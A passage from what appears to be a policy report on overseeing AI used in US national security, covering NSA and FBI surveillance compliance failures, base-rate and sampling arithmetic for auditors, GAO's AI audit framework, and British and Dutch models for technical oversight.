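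The people who used the data found this fault. The NSA's engineers could hardly have spotted it by reading their own code, because it originated with the companies. The NSA announced that it had dealt with the root cause, but documents later released to the American Civil Liberties Union showed that in October 2018 it again received records it was not entitled to. It suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

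Deleting all the records sacrificed a lot of data, but it was effective. An agency that had trained a model on those records would also have had to retrain or discard the model.

### What a sample of FBI files revealed

The NSA's inspector general missed the alert list partly because the office relied on what officials told it. The Justice Department's inspector general later got further by comparing documents when it reviewed the FBI's applications to the FISC for permission to monitor people in the United States. Since 2001, the FBI's Woods Procedures have required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application.

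The first review, in December 2019, examined the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and found 17 significant errors and omissions. They could not tell from one politically charged case whether the FBI was generally careless, so they drew a wider sample.

| Published | What reviewers examined | What they found |
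|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Four applications, all concerning Page | 17 significant errors and omissions |
| March 2020 | 29 applications from eight field offices over five years | Four files missing; apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, about 20 per application |
| March 2020 | Results of the FBI's and Justice Department's own checks on 42 applications | About 390 problems, in 39 of the 42 |
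| September 2021 | The same 29 applications, in more depth | More than 400 failures to follow the Woods Procedures |

The third row is the most awkward for the FBI because its own checks had been finding many mistakes for years, but nobody had put the results together and asked why the mistakes kept happening. The 2021 audit also reported that about 180 files were missing or incomplete, out of more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

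Many of the mistakes in these counts were trivial, such as a wrong date. The government told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, of which it considered only four material. The inspector general's staff chose the applications by judgement, so the results did not support a precise estimate for the whole FBI. Comparing an application with its file can show that a statement lacks support, but not that an agent left out something favourable to the suspect. Omissions were among the worst faults in the Page case, and finding them took months of interviews.

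Still, 25 out of 25 is hard to explain away. The reviewers needed only access to the files and the patience to check each statement, not technical expertise. The FBI and the Justice Department responded by adding training and checks, including checks for omissions.

More recently the inspector general has examined how the FBI searches section 702 data for information about Americans. FBI systems used to include that data in searches by default, and the court learned of hundreds of thousands of improper searches. In 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in. The official count of searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in the year ending November 2023 to 5,518 the next year. In October 2025 the inspector general reported that the widespread misuse of a few years earlier had ended.

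The report also described a problem similar to the one with the alert list. One FBI system had a filter that let staff narrow their results to messages involving a particular person. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter and concluded that using it on an American amounted to a new search. The FBI had not been recording it as one, so the official counts were too low by an unknown amount. Auditors reviewing searches could not have sampled these uses, because the log did not list them as searches.

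### How far this applies to AI

Deeks, in the Miller Center extract, expects that kind of legal error to become common once agencies use neural networks. The history only partly supports her, because all of these systems ran conventional software that behaved as it was programmed or configured to, so people could find out what it was doing. When the Justice Department's lawyers asked about the alert list, the NSA took five days to confirm the answer. Engineers could identify the part of the list that held the unapproved numbers and turn the process off.

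If the software that flagged the bakery's van turns out to flag delivery vans in general, engineers can retrain the model and test it again, but they cannot find and delete a line of code that mentions vans. The NSA had its answer in five days, but engineers studying this model might run experiments for a month and find only a likely cause.

But a model is only one component of an AI system. Ordinary software controls which images reach it, which version runs, who sees the alerts and what is logged, and any of those parts can fail as the alert list did. An end-to-end review would work for them with little change, and so would technical access controls. If an AI agent is allowed to search a database only with approved numbers, the safest arrangement is for conventional software to reject every other number the model submits.

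A reviewer can test the model itself as the NSA tested the bundles, by drawing outputs at random, comparing them with the facts and counting the mistakes. The sample has to be fairly large. Only about one bundle in 500 contained a domestic message, so a reviewer who examined 200 would probably have found none. The sample also has to include vehicles that the software did not flag, or the reviewer will miss those it should have flagged, much as the NSA's reviewers at first overlooked the single messages. The results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Bates had a similar worry about Upstream, because internet companies kept changing how they sent messages.

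To count mistakes, someone must also know the right answer. NSA staff could usually tell whether a message was domestic, although they could not for 224 of the 5,081 bundles. An analyst can often see from the footage whether a vehicle was a bakery van. A prediction that someone will become a threat is much harder to check.

Finally, lawyers and engineers need to agree on what the terms in the rules mean before anyone designs the log. In 2006 they needed to settle what counted as "archived", and at the FBI what counted as a search. Suppose an analyst asks a language model a question about one foreign suspect, and the model reads 10,000 stored messages, many of them from Americans, to answer it. The agency could record that as one search, as 10,000 or as none. Unless a lawyer raises the question beforehand, an auditor who asks how often the agency searched Americans' messages will get a number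 that depends on how the engineers chose to count.

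## The technical knowledge each reviewer needs beforehand

Much of the technical knowledge that reviewers need is basic, but it is much less useful if they learn it only after a case arrives. For example, an auditor who has never built a model can still ask what an agency counts as a search, as long as the auditor knows that the question matters.

Reviewers should learn beforehand whatever affects the evidence they ask for and the conditions they agree to. They can leave most of the analysis to specialists. If an auditor cannot calculate an error rate, a statistician can do it next month from the same records. But the statistician cannot test an old version of the model if the agency discarded it because the auditor never asked for it to be kept.

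### Why a good test result may mislead

Developers should test a model on examples it was not trained on, since a model can do well on familiar examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. This separation is easy to get wrong with drone video. If engineers randomly split the frames from one flight between the training and test data, the test will contain images almost identical to ones the model was trained on. A reviewer does not have to inspect the frames, but should ask whether the developers split them by flight, place or date, and should worry if nobody knows.

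Besides the false positive rate, a test report needs a figure for false negatives, the hostile vehicles that the software misses. Raising the alert threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses, so if an agency reports that it has halved its false alarms, the reviewer should ask whether the software now misses more hostile vehicles.

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. An engineer can check this by collecting past vehicles with similar scores and counting how many were hostile. A badly calibrated model may still rank vehicles in a sensible order, which is good enough for deciding which footage to watch first, but not for an officer who reads a score of 0.87 as an 87% chance that the vehicle is hostile. Calibration can fail when the software is moved from a road with many hostile vehicles to one with few, even if nobody changes the model.

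Other conditions change after deployment too. GAO's 2021 audit framework for AI distinguishes data drift from model drift. Data drift means that the incoming data no longer resembles the training data, as when snow covers roads that the model learned in summer. Model drift means that the relationship between inputs and predictions has changed. If militants start using bakery vans, the same picture may call for a different answer. The framework suggests that software for recognising objects may need less frequent checks than software for detecting fraudulent emails, because fraudsters adapt, while the appearance of objects rarely changes quickly. Software for recognising military targets may also need frequent checks, because people who know that drones are looking for them will try to disguise themselves.

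The framework advises agencies to decide in advance how much drift they will accept. A reviewer can ask for that limit without knowing how to measure drift. The reviewer also needs to know that every figure in a test report applies to one version of the model and one alert threshold.

Human approval of each output, which agencies often cite in response to concerns about errors, is reassuring only if the person giving it has the time and information to disagree. An analyst who handles 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. A reviewer who knows about automation bias will ask how many alerts arrive per shift and what share of them analysts reject.

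### What to learn and what to delegate

These ideas matter to everyone who reviews AI, but the three main roles need them at different times.

| Reviewer | Should know before a case arrives | Can leave to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Which records to request and who holds them; how to draw a random sample; how little a small clean sample proves; why figures for one version may not apply to the next | Running the model, designing test cases, studying its internal computations |
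| Lawyer | How the developers separated training and test data; how common real targets will be in the planned use; who sets the threshold; which changes should trigger a new review | Checking the dataset for overlap, measuring calibration, setting up automatic monitoring |
| Complaint handler | The difference between one mistake and a high error rate; which records are likely to disappear first; enough vocabulary to recognise a serious fault | Reproducing the output, finding the cause, estimating how many people the fault affected |

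The complaint handler has the least time, because an inspector general must decide within 14 days whether an urgent concern appears credible. Suppose an engineer writes that "recall fell to 60% after the March update". Recall is the share of real targets that a model catches, so the engineer is alleging that the software now misses four in ten. A handler who knows the term would ask the agency that day to preserve both versions, their settings and the test results, then use the remaining time to find an expert. Without that knowledge, the handler could mistake the complaint for a technical quarrel between colleagues.

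A lawyer has more time but gets fewer chances to correct an omission, especially after the agency signs a contract. GAO's framework recommends that contracts provide access to data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing.

Auditors can usually return to the agency with more questions, so they can delegate more to specialists. But they should be able to follow a specialist's reasoning well enough to challenge it. Two short calculations help a lot with this, and neither requires knowing how a model works.

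### When targets are rare

Suppose an agency uses a tool to screen 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. The tool detects 90% of the targets and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags are right, or 0.9%. The tool rarely errs about any particular harmless person, but it screens so many harmless people that its rare errors greatly outnumber its successes. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

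*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A vendor can measure *d* and *f* in a test, but *p* depends on whom the agency screens. The same tool might be quite useful for checking 500 known associates of a terrorist group but produce almost entirely false alarms at an airport.

A single accuracy figure can hide all this. The vendor could truthfully call the tool 99.9% accurate, because it is wrong about only 10,010 of the 10 million people. But a program that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 100 of them and so would be 99.999% accurate.

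A lawyer who knows this calculation can ask how many people the agency will screen, how many real targets it expects among them, and what happens to someone who is flagged. The agency may not know how many targets there are, but it can repeat the calculation with several guesses. With 1,000 targets instead of 100, about 8% of the flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right with 100 targets, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless person in 111,000.

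The tool may still be worth having. A person chosen at random from the 10 million has a one in 100,000 chance of being a target, while someone the tool flags has a chance of about one in 112. If an analyst spends an hour discreetly checking each flag, the agency could find up to 90 targets with a little over five years of one person's work. Putting all 10,090 flagged people on a watchlist without further checks would be much harder to defend. A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 would also be a very weak basis for probable cause without other evidence.

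### How many cases to check

The other calculation concerns sampling. Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen output is right is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error needs that number to be no more than 0.05. Using natural logarithms,

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

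so the auditor has to check 299 cases. If none of them is wrong, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

Small samples prove less than people tend to assume. If 5% of outputs were wrong, an auditor who checked 60 would still have a 4.6% chance of finding no errors, so a clean sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest error rate compatible with a clean sample. For thirty clean cases, that is about 10%.

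If an agency says it "reviewed a sample and found no problems", an auditor who understands this will ask how many cases staff checked, how they chose them and how they knew the right answers. The formula works only for cases chosen at random, so 299 examples that the system's developers picked could prove very little.

Sample size matters especially for small groups. If a tenth of the messages that a tool reads are in a minority dialect, a random sample of 299 will contain about 30 of them. Even if the auditor finds no errors, the error rate for dialect speakers could be close to 10%. The auditor can address this by drawing a separate sample of messages in the dialect.

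Large faults are much easier to find by sampling. When only 11% of the numbers on the NSA's alert list had approval, two numbers drawn at random would have included an unapproved one almost 99 times in 100. The NSA's inspectors had relied on a written assurance instead of checking a sample.

But random sampling is a poor way to find missed targets. In the screening example, 10 targets remain among almost 10 million people whom the tool did not flag. An auditor would have to check about 2.6 million of those people to have a 95% chance of including even one target. A more practical test is to plant records that resemble those of known targets and count how many the tool flags. A specialist should help design the planted records, because invented targets can easily be more obvious than real ones.

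### What officials know now

There is little public evidence about how well reviewers understand any of this, and the best-known evidence concerns officials in general. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI met many officials who admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts, and the commission concluded that "many if not most end users" would need a baseline understanding of AI's limitations. The passage quoted by the Miller Center does not single out auditors or lawyers. Officials have used AI more since then, but daily chatbot use does not teach them how to interpret a false positive rate.

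In the same extract, Deeks quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, on why senior people fall behind. They must make decisions about technologies that did not exist when they were educated, and very few have the "time, talent and taste" to catch up. This is a good reason to concentrate their training on error rates and sampling, because the same arithmetic will still apply next year, when the models will have changed.

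In 2019 Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general of the intelligence community, warned of an "investment asymmetry" between using AI and overseeing it, which could lead to an "accountability deficit", according to the trade journalist Strout. Public reports described plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but Atkinson saw little sign that oversight was a priority. His office brought in experts to speak to the intelligence agencies' inspectors general. Federal Times reported that by that November the office had also begun to list the agencies' existing and planned AI projects, compiled a list of courses for the inspectors general's staff, and started exploring a shared community across their offices.

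These were sensible steps, and the list of projects could have been especially valuable. But Atkinson lost the job five months later, and there seems to be no public account of how many people took the courses or whether anyone kept the list up to date. Any training seems to have had a limited effect on practice, since none of the audits published since then includes an error rate.

### GAO's audit framework

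Auditors at least have a good written guide in GAO's framework, which groups 31 key practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it suggests questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. To write it, GAO held a forum with 23 experts in September 2020, conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. GAO generally included a practice only if at least two independent sources considered it important.

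Besides reviewing paperwork, auditors using the framework are supposed to run test cases through a model to see whether they can reproduce its results and to measure its accuracy. The framework also recommends checking whether a system performs differently for different populations. An auditor who followed it when examining the dialect tool would have a reasonable chance of finding the bias.

One forum participant complained that people confuse governing ordinary information technology with governing AI. The Department of Energy's auditors later found an example in an intelligence office that planned to rely on its ordinary software controls for AI.

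The framework does not set acceptable error rates, because these depend on the use, and it contains no specific criteria for privacy or cybersecurity risks. It also predates the wide use of large language models and AI agents. An auditor can adapt most of its questions to an agent that searches databases and writes reports, but has to decide what counts as one case. For example, an agent might take 50 steps to produce a report and make a mistake in one of them. The error rate is 2% if each step counts as a case, and 100% if the whole report does.

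Using the framework also requires someone who can run the test cases, and such people may be hard to find inside DOD. In 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. DOD planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. An inspector general seeking an expert from another part of the department may therefore have to rely on personal contacts, and may end up borrowing someone from the team under review.

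GAO has listed gaps in the federal government's science and technology skills as a high-risk problem since 2001, before machine learning became as popular as it is now.

### The curriculum that NSPM-11 ordered

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum is supposed to train "relevant personnel" to use AI according to applicable guidance and to keep up with what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The memorandum does not specify whether auditors, lawyers or complaint handlers are relevant personnel.

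There seems to be no public sign that the curriculum exists, although the agencies may have issued it internally. DOD is working on something similar. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of the department's security training academy said it was creating "very basic" but mandatory AI training. Nothing public connects this training to NSPM-11. If it is part of the curriculum, it is at least two months late.

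Other training targets particular groups of staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that AI is becoming a mandatory subject for DOD's cybersecurity workforce, which is 24,000 people short of about 240,000. Novelly (2026) reports in *Want to join NGA?* that staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency are also getting new training.

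A course for everyone in DOD would presumably also reach its lawyers and inspectors, which would be useful because people who have used a model and noticed its mistakes are likely to ask better questions about it. But a basic course will probably concentrate on using AI safely and productively, while reviewers also need to learn how to judge somebody else's evidence that a system works.

DOD's cybersecurity recruiters are starting to test applicants on realistic tasks instead of relying on their qualifications, Vincent reports. An inspector general could do the same with auditors by giving them a favorable test report that omits the number of targets and seeing how many ask for it.

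### Four ways to supply the expertise

Training existing staff is the cheapest option and reaches the most people. Auditors already understand evidence, and many have drawn samples of invoices, so the calculations above should take only days to teach. But a short course will not prepare them to run a classified model or recognise a badly designed test.

Hiring technologists would fill that gap, though they can earn far more at AI companies. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit technical staff and speed up AI adoption. An inspector general's office would have to compete for these recruits with the programmes it audits. A small office might also have too little AI work to keep a good specialist busy or their skills current.

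A shared team would suit the intelligence agencies' inspectors general better. Half a dozen specialists could move between the offices, compare faults across agencies and use the same test methods. Each office would still choose its own audits. The main obstacle is secrecy, because every agency would have to admit the specialists to its compartments. The agencies would save months by agreeing, before any case arose, to admit one or two of them to each major AI programme.

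Such a team would also need cleared computers to work on. NSPM-11 ordered a plan for advanced computing that should include an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The White House did not say whether inspectors general could use the range. If they could, they would not each have to buy their own computers, but the agencies running the range should not be able to see the inspectors' questions.

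The fourth option is a panel of outside experts, which the United Kingdom set up under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, appoints the Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Commissioner's office (IPCO) and the judges who help approve warrants. Its present members include a computing scientist, a professor of probability and two people with long experience in government and industry, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*. Its first full year of operation was 2019. The panel does not advise on law, partisan politics or moral philosophy, and its advice is not binding, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

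This division of work is attractive because it gives the judges technical advice without asking engineers to decide what is lawful. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference the advice makes, because IPCO considers much of it too sensitive to publish.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a public document from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, lists questions covering a model's life from the first idea to the use of its results. It is shorter than GAO's framework and in some ways sharper. Its questions include why an ordinary rule would not work, who may change a model's settings, whether results arrive too fast for people to inspect, and whether one model's output goes straight into another model's training data without human intervention. An American auditor might not think of that last question, which matters because the next model could learn from a false flag to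 flag the same person. The aid is not official policy and supplies no correct answers, so it cannot replace criteria.

In the Netherlands, a three-member body known as the TIB must approve many of the intelligence services' intrusive operations before they begin. Two of its members have been judges, and the third is a technical expert with an equal vote, which gives the expert more influence than an advisory role would. A separate committee, CTIVD, reviews the services' work and has investigated their interception of cables and their use of automated tools to search public sources. In 2022 the TIB's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned over a proposed law that would have moved much of the assessment of technical risk out of the TIB.

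The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one of them as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million. Around the same time, the Department of Homeland Security alone planned to hire 50 AI specialists, which is roughly the imbalance Atkinson had warned about.

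Just Security recommended that Congress either enlarge the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or create a new board for AI, with full-time members and a committee of outside technical experts. It also recommended giving the overseer an explicit right to information about training data, testing and models. The board later lost its quorum when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, in January 2025.

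A combination would probably work best. Everyone who audits, reviews or receives complaints about AI should learn the basics, and a shared team should do the testing. An outside panel could write and check the methods, which requires much less access to secrets than examining individual systems. Unlike the oversight board, the shared team could start without a new law if the inspectors general agreed and their budgets allowed it.

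### Knowledge without access

Reviewers lack access more than they lack technical knowledge. Training in statistics would not have helped the lawyers whom the White House kept out of Stellar Wind, and an agency could even offer training instead of opening its records. If Congress had to choose between a course for the IC IG's auditors and the direct electronic access they have requested, it should choose the access.

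An auditor needs technical knowledge to know what to request. The rare-target calculation, for example, requires only the number of people screened, an estimate of the number of targets and two error rates. An agency can hardly call a request for those figures impractical. If it refuses, the inspector general can tell Congress exactly what is missing, which is much harder for the agency to dismiss than a general complaint about poor cooperation.

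### Experts who share the agency's outlook

Technical experts may also come to see things as the agency does. People who understand both machine learning and classified work have often gained their experience at intelligence agencies or their suppliers, and may hope to return. Even those who don't will spend their days with engineers who are proud of the system and know more about it than anyone else. Just Security warns that agencies' own civil liberties offices are often captured or sidelined in this way, and there is no obvious reason technologists would be any different.

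The British panel illustrates the difficulty of acquiring this knowledge while staying independent of the government. Two of its five members have worked for government agencies, though one of them has also worked on projects for privacy groups. During its first full year, the panel received briefings from the security services, among others. A panel without such members might not know where the important records were, and one that refused briefings would understand the systems less well.

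Some precautions are fairly easy. The overseer, not the agency, can choose the experts, as in Britain, where the experts also record their interests on IPCO's website. An inspector general can bar specialists from reviewing a programme they recently worked on. Before running a test, the team can write down what result would count as a failure, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a disappointing error rate was acceptable.

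Generalists who know the basics are a further safeguard because they don't have to take a specialist's judgement on trust. Suppose a specialist who has spent three years around an agency's engineers reports that its screening tool is 99.9% accurate and considers this good. An auditor who knows that most flags can still be wrong when the tool is looking for something rare will ask how many of last month's flags were correct.
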